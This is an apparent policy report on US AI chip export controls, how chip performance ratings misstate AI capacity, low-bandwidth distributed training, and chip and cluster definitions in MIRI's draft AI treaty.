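The foundry calculates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. If the process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a package reaches the limit of 30 billion at 300 square millimetres of die area. The foundry can do this without knowing the design's performance, and the designer cannot change the result by mislabelling the product. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far above the limit.

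Counting all the dies in a package together prevents a designer from evading the limit by splitting a large chip into small dies that sit side by side. The designer can still put the dies in separate packages and connect those on a circuit board. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that most AI chips use, the rule also scheduled increases in the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. This avoids some of the lag of the 1990s, when officials usually raised the computer threshold only after ordinary products had reached it.

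BIS had put separate controls on that memory a month earlier, in December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covered memory stacks with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, but not memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese data centres could therefore still import H20s containing the same kind of memory, although Chinese chip designers could no longer import the stacks themselves.

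### Quotas that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first to propose national quotas of computing capacity. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule divided the world into three tiers. Countries in the middle tier, which were neither close allies nor under American arms embargoes, would each have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, over a set period. A country that gave the United States certain government assurances could have doubled its quota.

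This quota was a true counting rule, and an exporter could have filled it with 790 million TPP of old or new chips. But after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody learned how well such a quota would have worked.

### Memory bandwidth

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA in a private letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The published export-control entry did not change. According to chipmakers' accounts of the letters, the memory bandwidth limit was 1,400 GB/s. NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments that quarter.

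NVIDIA again designed chips to stay below the memory bandwidth threshold. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the company was preparing a chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. The same month, NVIDIA released a second version of the RTX 5090D, with memory bandwidth cut from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s.

By then the government had changed its mind about the H20. In July it told NVIDIA that it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue from those sales. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, had called the controls a failure in May, arguing that they had encouraged Chinese competitors. In December, eight months after the government had stopped sales of the H20, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 to China. The H200 has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s and the same TPP as the H100, 15,832, which is almost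 seven times the H20's.

### The January 2026 rule

Under the rule that put this into effect, published on 15 January 2026, officials consider applications to export a chip to China case by case if it has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Previously, they presumed they would refuse such applications. The same chips still need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s and a TPP of about 20,918, which is 0.4% below the limit. NVIDIA's B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s, is well above both limits.

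Earlier limits gave chipmakers a reason to design products just below them. The 2026 rule discourages this by tying exports to American sales. According to its summary, the new treatment applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The exporter must also show that the total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers since its launch. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would have no American sales, so its export allowance would be zero.

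For a single product, a cap in TPP is equivalent to a cap on the number of chips. The cap rises with US sales, allowing China one more chip for every two sold in the United States. If American customers had received 400,000 units, China could receive up to 200,000. The cap does not count chips that either country buys from other suppliers. The stated purpose of the conditions was to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States and that sales to China would not delay American orders.

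The definition of memory bandwidth covers memory both inside and outside the processor's package, so a chipmaker cannot reduce the total by moving memory from one to the other. It excludes memory that the chip reaches through its links to other chips, if the chipmaker counts that traffic in the chip's link speed. Exporters must report the link speed, but the rule does not limit it. A new design could in principle get some of its data through these links and stay below 6,500 GB/s.

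Before every shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips do not exceed the specifications in the application. The laboratory chooses a representative sample to test. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. This is the clearest example in the US rules of someone other than the seller checking a chip's rating, and it resembles the technical exhibitions under the START treaties. Because the testing takes place before export, it cannot show where the chips go or what happens to them later.

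The exporter must also describe the buyer's security measures and list the customers in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely. The case-by-case treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume that they will refuse licences for a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

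Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reported a fierce debate in industry, the administration and Congress about whether such controls were too weak or so strict that sales would be effectively impossible. The first complaint concerns the rule's thresholds, which allow much faster chips than before, and the second concerns the long list of certifications required for each sale.

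### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

These rules all concerned who received a chip, so a Chinese company could instead rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not an export. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014.

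The 2023 rules also required licences for chips sent to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but many exporters were unsure whether this still applied after the government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The confirmation did not resolve the issue of data centres owned by other companies.

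BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. (It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.) It requires a licence to export AI chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement therefore depends on the location of the customer's headquarters, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as covering data centres located in embargoed countries.

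BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of the existing controls, because those companies already needed licences to obtain the chips themselves. It argues that large amounts of rented computing power could help foreign militaries and intelligence services with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction.

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which 758 H100s (at 15,832 TPP each) or 334 B200s would exceed. The government had already used an aggregate limit in October 2022, when it defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly 400 racks. The 2026 rule depends on how the owner connects and uses the machines instead of how tightly they are packed.

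According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay below the limit by putting 500 H100s in each of two buildings and running them as one system. But most cloud companies connect their sites in some way, and the definition leaves room for argument about when several sites become a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the capacity they rent to Chinese companies from the rest, and expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important topics in the public comments.

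The limit also applies to the rate of computing, not the total amount, so a customer who rents 757 H100s stays below it however long the rental lasts. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. That would take about five months on 757 H100s, so the limit would slow such a project but not rule it out. The limit is a greater obstacle to training more recent models, which generally take much more computing. A customer could get more total capacity by renting from several unconnected companies, but that capacity would be difficult to use for training a single model.

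### Changes of use and exempt uses

Export controls usually apply when goods move, but the November rule also applies when their use changes. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the limit to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. New START also let an item's status change without a sale, but the owner had to notify the other side. The United States has no comparable information about foreign data centres and relies mainly on their operators and suppliers to check who the customers are.

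The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which raises the same difficulty that the Chemical Weapons Convention has with chlorine. Recommender systems for hundreds of millions of users can need thousands of AI chips, and the same chips can train a language model when demand is low. An inspector could not tell the two uses apart by counting chips and would need records of what the chips had run.

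The rule separately requires licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers file reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

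The rule removed two of the three ways to overcome the presumption about foundry chips for designers located in, or with parent companies in, those five countries, China and several other countries. These designers must now be approved or authorised themselves; a transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager is no longer enough. 이 describes the aim as stopping Chinese-funded shell companies in South-East Asia from splitting AI chips into parts with fewer than 30 billion transistors each and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. Small designers had relied most on the transistor count, and Korean foundries and packagers feared losing their orders.

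Morrison Foerster's main legal objection is that the rule contains "significant but contestable" claims about earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators had relied for years on BIS's opinion that such service was not an export. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

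It appeared days after Huang resigned from NVIDIA following reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting NVIDIA chips. Johnson mentions reports that the former executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals between NVIDIA and Megaspeed. If Megaspeed did send chips to China, the entry already covered those chips, so a better definition would not have stopped them.

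### Failed definitions and changed policies

The A800 and H800 are the clearest evidence of a failed definition. The government had the same aim in October 2023 as a year earlier, and the new chips had defeated it with little disadvantage to their buyers. The government fixed the definition by removing link speed from the control list entry.

The H20 is a more mixed case. The limit on TPP worked as BIS intended, since Chinese buyers got a chip with 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance. The definition's only failure was that it left out memory bandwidth, which mattered more as companies used more of their chips to run models. But in 2025 the government banned the H20 and allowed it again three months later without any change in the chip, so these decisions mostly reflect changing policy on trade with China.

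The 2026 limit of 21,000 is also a policy choice. No new product had made the old threshold of 4,800 unworkable, and that threshold still determines which chips need a licence. The two numbers therefore don't show that a TPP limit has to rise more than fourfold in a little over two years. The November rule addressed a gap in what the law counts as an export, similar to the gap that let the Soviet Union keep tanks beyond the Urals.

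For treaty drafters, the most useful evidence is probably how quickly each side responded. NVIDIA needed weeks or months to offer a chip below each new threshold, while the US government took a year to close the first gap and about 17 months to act on the H20. The government could act alone, unlike the parties to a treaty that changes only by consensus.

Sellers under export rules also have different incentives from governments under a treaty. NVIDIA earned money from every chip it sold just below a limit and gained nothing if the limit achieved its purpose. It worked openly because it needed to advertise the chips and faced penalties for breaking the law. A government in a treaty might want its rival to keep to the limits too, and so might not exploit small gaps in them. If it decided to cheat, it could build chips for its own use without data sheets or marketing, and a test based on marketing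 would be useless against them.

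## Whether rated performance predicts useful AI capacity

US export controls rate an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can calculate from the chip's data sheet. An H100-equivalent is a fixed amount of TPP, so counting chips in H100-equivalents is fair only if two chips with the same TPP can do about the same amount of AI work. That depends on the bit length of the numbers a developer uses, whether the chip is training a model or generating text, and the other chips it works with.

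### One chip with several scores

On the H100, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed, so 16-bit and 8-bit numbers give the same TPP. This doesn't hold for newer chips such as NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The table uses dense speeds from NVIDIA's specifications, except for the 8-bit integer speed, which comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years*. The last two columns are calculated from the speeds.

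| Number format on Rubin | Trillion operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit | 35,000 | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 64,000 | 4.0 |
| 64-bit | 33 | 2,112 | 0.13 |
| 8-bit integer (whole numbers only) | 250 | 2,000 | 0.13 |

The BIS formula uses the highest score, so one Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100s. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gets only the speed of four H100s. A company that generates text with 4-bit numbers may get much more than 8.8, because the H100 has no fast 4-bit format. It would have to use 8-bit numbers, and Rubin would perform almost 18 times as many operations per second. The formula counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one, which makes sense only if the shorter numbers are half as useful.

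Four-bit numbers may be nearly as useful as 8-bit numbers for running a finished model. NVIDIA reports that models using its 4-bit format are often within about 1% of their 8-bit accuracy, though it has an interest in selling 4-bit chips. The format gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits in practice. If negotiators counted the scaling factors, Rubin's 4-bit TPP would rise by an eighth, to 157,500.

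A treaty that counts operations in only one number format could misrate later chips, because chipmakers change which formats they support. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 8-bit integer speeds of 4,500 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's B200 and 319 trillion for its successor, the B300. A 2022 treaty that counted only 8-bit integer operations would have rated the H100 correctly but would now rate a Rubin GPU at about an eighth of an H100. The Wassenaar formula, which counts only 64-bit arithmetic, would rate Rubin at half an H100.

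NVIDIA's B300, from the Blackwell Ultra generation, has a smaller gap between formats. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, it is 1.5 times as fast as the B200 with 4-bit numbers and no faster with 8-bit or 16-bit ones. It therefore scores 54,000 (3.4 H100-equivalents) in 4-bit and 36,000 (2.3 H100-equivalents) in the other formats. NVIDIA's own figures for 4-bit speed differ. Its article on the design gives 15,000 trillion operations per second, while the specifications of its eight-chip B300 server work out at 13,500 per chip.

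Most published comparisons of Rubin with older chips come from NVIDIA and follow the ratings closely. NVIDIA's claim that Rubin trains models 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell matches the ratio of the two chips' dense 4-bit speeds. Its claim that Rubin runs models five times as fast appears to compare Rubin's sparse speed, 50,000 trillion operations per second, with Blackwell's dense speed, 10,000 trillion. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post, offers the hypothesis that a rack of Rubin chips will be only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a Blackwell Ultra rack for most existing software. That range is closer to the ratio of the chips' 16-bit scores, 1.8, than to the ratio of their highest scores, 2.6.

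### Generating text

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each of them. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them and only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. With a single user, the processor would be idle more than 99% of the time, and a faster processor would not speed up the output.

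When a chip reads a prompt, by contrast, it already has all the tokens and can process them together. It therefore reads each parameter once for many tokens, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast it processes the prompt. The table shows the highest rates that three chips' ratings allow for this model.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Tokens generated per second for one user | Prompt tokens read per second |
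| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 48 | 14,100 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 69 | 14,100 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 57 | 2,100 |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but can generate text 43% faster. The H20, NVIDIA's reduced chip for China, can generate text 19% faster than the H100 despite its much lower TPP.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. At about 37 users, the H20's slower arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and its lead starts to shrink. The two chips are level at 44 users, and at 295 the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. These figures are theoretical ceilings that real systems don't reach. They also leave out the stored record of each conversation, which the chip has to read again for every token. Long conversations therefore favour the H20, which has more memory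 bandwidth, and would keep it ahead at somewhat more than 44 users.

If a treaty counted only TPP, a party could hold 6.7 H20s in place of each H100. When serving small groups of users, those H20s could generate up to eight times as much text as the H100. The extra output would also matter for training, since developers now train models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones.

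A party could also use a few fast processors to process prompts and many H20s to generate the replies. Chipmakers are already designing for this division of work. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a platform with three computing chips, each suited to a different phase of AI work.

TPP also counts only multiplication and addition. Language models calculate many exponentials when they weigh the importance of earlier words, and this can become a bottleneck in long texts. NVIDIA roughly doubled the speed of exponentials between Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, but this did not raise the chip's TPP.

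### Training across slow links

A definition of a cluster could count chips together only if they are in the same building or connected by fast links. This works if training a large model requires such links, as it did until recently. In conventional training across several groups of chips, each group has a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the groups average the parameter changes they have calculated. For a model with billions of parameters, they must send billions of numbers every few seconds.

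DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each group of chips train alone for many steps and then share only the net change to the model. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the loss of quality in a small language model trained by two groups that synchronised every 128 steps. DiLoCo moved 94 GB of data in total, and a more compressed method moved 6.7 GB. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.13 with conventional training, 35.35 with DiLoCo and 35.48 with the compressed method. The compressed method's perplexity was about 4% higher than that of conventional training.

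Larger runs have followed. Their efficiency figures measure different things, so they are not directly comparable.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Link speed | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | Internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 sites, each with at least 8 B200s | 0.5 Gbit/s down, 0.11 up | Computing 94.5% of the time |
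| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | About 60 volunteers' GPUs and 44 of the company's own | At least 0.2 Gbit/s down | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of rated speed |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | 8 groups of chips in four US regions | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | About as fast as in one data centre |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these models. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report that each site trained alone for 20 minutes, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, each rounded to 2 bits. The exchange took 70 seconds. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, because the two models learned from different data.

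Each Covenant site had to hold a complete copy of the model, so it needed eight large chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement by splitting the model into seven stages. Most contributors had a single gaming or workstation card. Outsiders joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run. The pooled hardware was rated at 39,749 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 40 H100-equivalents. At 63% efficiency, it did the work of about 25 H100s in a normal cluster.

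The Pluralis model was slightly worse than a reference model trained in one cluster. But the reference run used the same compression and stopped before the halfway point, so the comparison does not show how much the compression itself reduced quality.

Google's work gives the best estimate of how much bandwidth the newer methods save. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step. Conventional training needed links of 183 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 90% of the time, while their method needed 3 Gbit/s, or 0.75 Gbit/s with 4-bit messages. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained with their method scored about as well on text and image tests as conventionally trained ones.

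For the real run in the table, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the method was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances. According to the technical paper, this comparison is somewhat contrived because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth.

The same method also works with mixed hardware. Google trained a small model on two generations of its TPU chips, some of which were at least 18% slower than others, without leaving the faster ones idle or making the model worse. A party could therefore combine old and new chips that a treaty counted at different rates.

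These experiments are still small. Twenty sites with eight B200s each have 364 H100-equivalents, while Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its Llama 3 405B model in 2024. Dividing a run among more sites also reduces the model's performance. Google's small models did slightly worse with 16 groups than with eight, though Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect the difference to be smaller for larger models. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a similar method for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

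For a treaty, the link speeds matter more than the model sizes. One draft treaty counts chips as part of the same cluster if they are linked at 25 Gbit/s, which is 50 times the download speed at a Covenant site. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 Gbit/s would cover Covenant's training run, but it would also count most of the world's data centres, and many homes, as one cluster. Limiting the number of chips in one place would work somewhat better, because it would push an evader from Covenant's method towards Pluralis's less efficient one.

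Traffic between sites may not help inspectors much either. In the method that Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026), in *SPICE*, tested on a very small model, each site sends a small part of its parameters to a few partners that change every round. With 16 sites, each can send a fifteenth of the data that conventional averaging requires. Yet inspectors would need to rule out large, scattered collections of chips as well as hidden data centres, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

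### Limits in firmware and limits in silicon

A chip's rating also has to stay accurate after the sale. A maker can slow a chip by leaving circuits out of the design, by permanently disconnecting some of them at the factory, or by limiting them with firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The first method can't be reversed and the second is meant to be irreversible, but a firmware limit lasts only as long as the chip blocks other firmware.

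One of NVIDIA's software limits has failed before. In February 2021, the company introduced the RTX 3060, a gaming card that slowed down when it detected that it was being used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A month later, NVIDIA released a test version of its driver that removed the limit on some systems, and said the release was a mistake. While that limit only had to discourage miners, a treaty limit would have to hold against governments, one of which might have authority over the company that writes the firmware.

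BIS anticipated part of this problem in the first US rule on AI chips, issued in October 2022. The rule covered chips that could be programmed to reach a link speed of 600 GB/s, as well as chips that already reached it. NVIDIA said that its slower A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Outsiders had to rely largely on the company's word, because a speed test measures only how a chip performs with its current firmware. The laboratory tests in the 2026 rule on sales to China have the same weakness.

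Ideally, inspectors would scan a chip's layout to check that it matches the declared design, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved problem. The paper also predicts that determined states will be able to get around safeguards built into chips until research has advanced considerably, and says that insecure chips may need replacing.

Until then, the cautious counting rule is to ignore firmware limits and rate each chip at the full speed of its working circuits. START I's attribution rule treated lightly loaded missiles similarly.

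Some properties also depend on parts outside the chip. A gaming card's memory is on the circuit board, and workshops in China have moved RTX 4090 processors to new boards. Most data-centre chips have their memory inside the sealed package, where it is much harder to change.

### The price of more parameters

Of the properties that rated performance leaves out, memory bandwidth is the easiest to add because chipmakers publish it. A treaty could compare each chip with the H100 on both rated performance and memory bandwidth, and count the higher result.

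| Chip | H100s by TPP | H100s by memory bandwidth | Count under the higher-result rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B300 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Rubin | 8.8 | 5.7 | 8.8 |

The rule would raise the H20's count eightfold and hardly change the count for the newest chips. It would overstate the capacity of a party that used its H20s only for training. Separate ceilings for TPP and bandwidth would be more accurate, but each party would have to declare and defend two totals.

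Reporting a second figure would add little paperwork, since US licence applications already have to state the total TPP of each item, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Agreeing on the figures would be harder. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave Rubin a memory bandwidth of 22,000 GB/s, while NVIDIA's current specifications list 19,200 GB/s, or 13% less. The parties would have to decide whose measurement to use and which memory to include.

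Adding parameters to a definition carries a different risk from adding them to a count. If a chip is covered only when it exceeds every threshold, each new threshold gives designers another way to avoid coverage, as link speed did in 2022. If exceeding any one threshold is enough, designers lose that option, but the treaty covers more ordinary products. Combining the parameters in one formula avoids this choice but gives the formula more parts that can go out of date, as the Bureau of Industry and Security found with composite theoretical performance.

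Link speed would make a poor third parameter. It would help identify chips built for large clusters, but the Covenant and Google runs suggest that slow connections between groups of chips no longer prevent them from training a model together. How fast a chip computes exponentials also affects real work, but a treaty would need a standard way to measure it, and the gain in accuracy would probably be too small to justify the negotiation.

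## How draft AI treaties define chips and clusters

The fullest draft treaty on AI chips so far comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. They published the draft in November 2025 and have since changed some of its definitions.

The draft bans training AI models with more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴. Inspectors cannot monitor training on hardware they do not know about, so each country must bring every "covered chip cluster" into facilities declared to an international technical body. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

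### From chip to cluster

The definitions start with the "advanced computer chip", which is any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. This covers older technology than the US presumption about foundry chips, which starts at 16 nanometres.

The draft defines an AI chip as an advanced chip "designed primarily for AI computations", including GPUs and TPUs. The definition may also include hardware designed for something else that owners can effectively repurpose. The first part depends on the maker's purpose and the second on what the chip can do. Gaming cards probably fail the first part, but they are GPUs and people use them for AI. The draft leaves a more precise definition to a future annex.

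Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They say they rely instead on a cluster's total capacity, so any chips an owner could configure for AI need monitoring if their combined capacity exceeds the limit.

The unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, which the current draft defines as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second "or" a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The two measures agree for the H100 but not for newer chips. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU counts as four H100s by the first measure and almost nine by the second. A later sentence totals cluster capacity in TPP, which suggests that TPP takes precedence. But the draft does not specify which TPP to use when a chip scores differently in different number formats. The US rule uses the highest.

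A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That is a TPP of 253,184, about a forty-seventh of the 12 million TPP limit in the US rule of November 2026. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
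- They are networked to perform workloads together.

Co-location is the easiest test to check, because inspectors can count chips without tracing cables. However, the draft does not say how close together the chips must be, or whether it matters who owns them. If three companies each rented space for an eight-chip server in the same building, the three servers would apparently count as a covered cluster.

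Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Since the test adds up the speeds of the links, sixty servers with 0.5 Gbit/s each could exceed that threshold. The last test has no minimum speed, so it could cover training over slow connections, but inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing.

Read literally, "any set of AI chips" does not need to meet any of these tests and could include unconnected chips in different cities. The drafters presumably did not mean this, because another article lets smaller groups of chips stay unmonitored if nobody aggregates or networks them.

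The draft gives five examples of covered clusters: NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a group of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer. These work as a short type list but do not help with borderline cases, since even the three H100 servers are 50% above the limit.

The current text also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this makes secret training across many small sites much more expensive and easier to detect, because each site can have fewer chips. The draft's article on consolidating chips and its appendix on finding them still describe the limit only in terms of computing capacity.

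### Why the limit is sixteen

Scher and colleagues wanted a limit high enough that ordinary people would not reach it by accident, but low enough that a banned training run on any unmonitored cluster would be very slow. MIRI's *Summary* estimates that one H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, and that a well-funded university laboratory has about 16 H100s.

Their calculation assumes that a developer trains with 8-bit numbers and gets half of the chips' peak speed. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 16 of them would perform:

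16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 = 15,832 trillion operations per second

At that speed, 10²² operations take about 7.3 days and 10²⁴ take about two years, which matches the draft's figures. The calculation counts each 8-bit operation as a full operation because the draft measures training by the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

The table gives the same calculation for other cluster sizes, along with the draft's schedule for registering them.

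| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The schedule conflicts with the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters, including the smallest.

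The two-year figure also does not apply to every banned run. The draft sets a stricter limit of 10²³ operations for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in 73 days. Anyone can already download many powerful models, so someone trying to evade the treaty might well start with one.

The time also depends on the number format. At the 16-chip limit, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take four years with 16-bit numbers, two years with 8-bit numbers and one year with 4-bit numbers on newer chips designed for them.

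### Two servers exactly on the line

The definition covers clusters "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents, while the article on consolidation lets chips stay unmonitored if their capacity is "less than" 16, so a cluster of exactly 16 fits neither description. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers have exactly that capacity, and exactly 1,280 GB of memory.

Rounding could decide whether two servers with eight H100s each exceed the limit. By NVIDIA's specifications, an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 16 of them have 253,312. An earlier version of the definitions, *Article II* on the website If Anyone Builds It, rounds the H100's TPP up to 15,840, which sets the limit at 253,440, just above the servers' total. The current version rounds down, which puts the limit just below that total. Drafters could avoid this by basing the limit on a number of chips that standard servers do not add up to, such as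 18.

### Who may change the definitions

An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement. The technical body proposes changes to the definitions through its Director-General, and either country can veto them. Other parties can recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them.

In urgent cases, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits or the size at which a cluster is covered. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either government could end it by withholding approval. Thirty days is also a short time to find and move newly covered chips. The emergency power does not extend to the definition of an AI chip, so covering a new kind of processor outside that definition would require the ordinary procedure.

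Changes under the MIRI draft could be made much faster than changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which take about a year even if nobody objects. But a two-thirds majority can overrule an objection under the convention, while a single objection from the United States or China is final under the MIRI draft.

Delay in revising the limits could be a problem if chips keep improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development during which computing power continues to grow. A country that cheats can then catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the others less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can be sustained for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These periods depend on the example's assumptions, but all are shorter than the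 three years between the MIRI draft's review conferences, so the technical body would probably have to revise the limits between conferences.

### Whether sixteen is too low or too high

One reader of the draft thought a limit of 16 H100s was a bit too low. The largest training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years with 16-bit numbers. Since those runs have not caused a catastrophe, the reader suggested 64 instead. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 H100s would take about 50 years to train a model like today's best.

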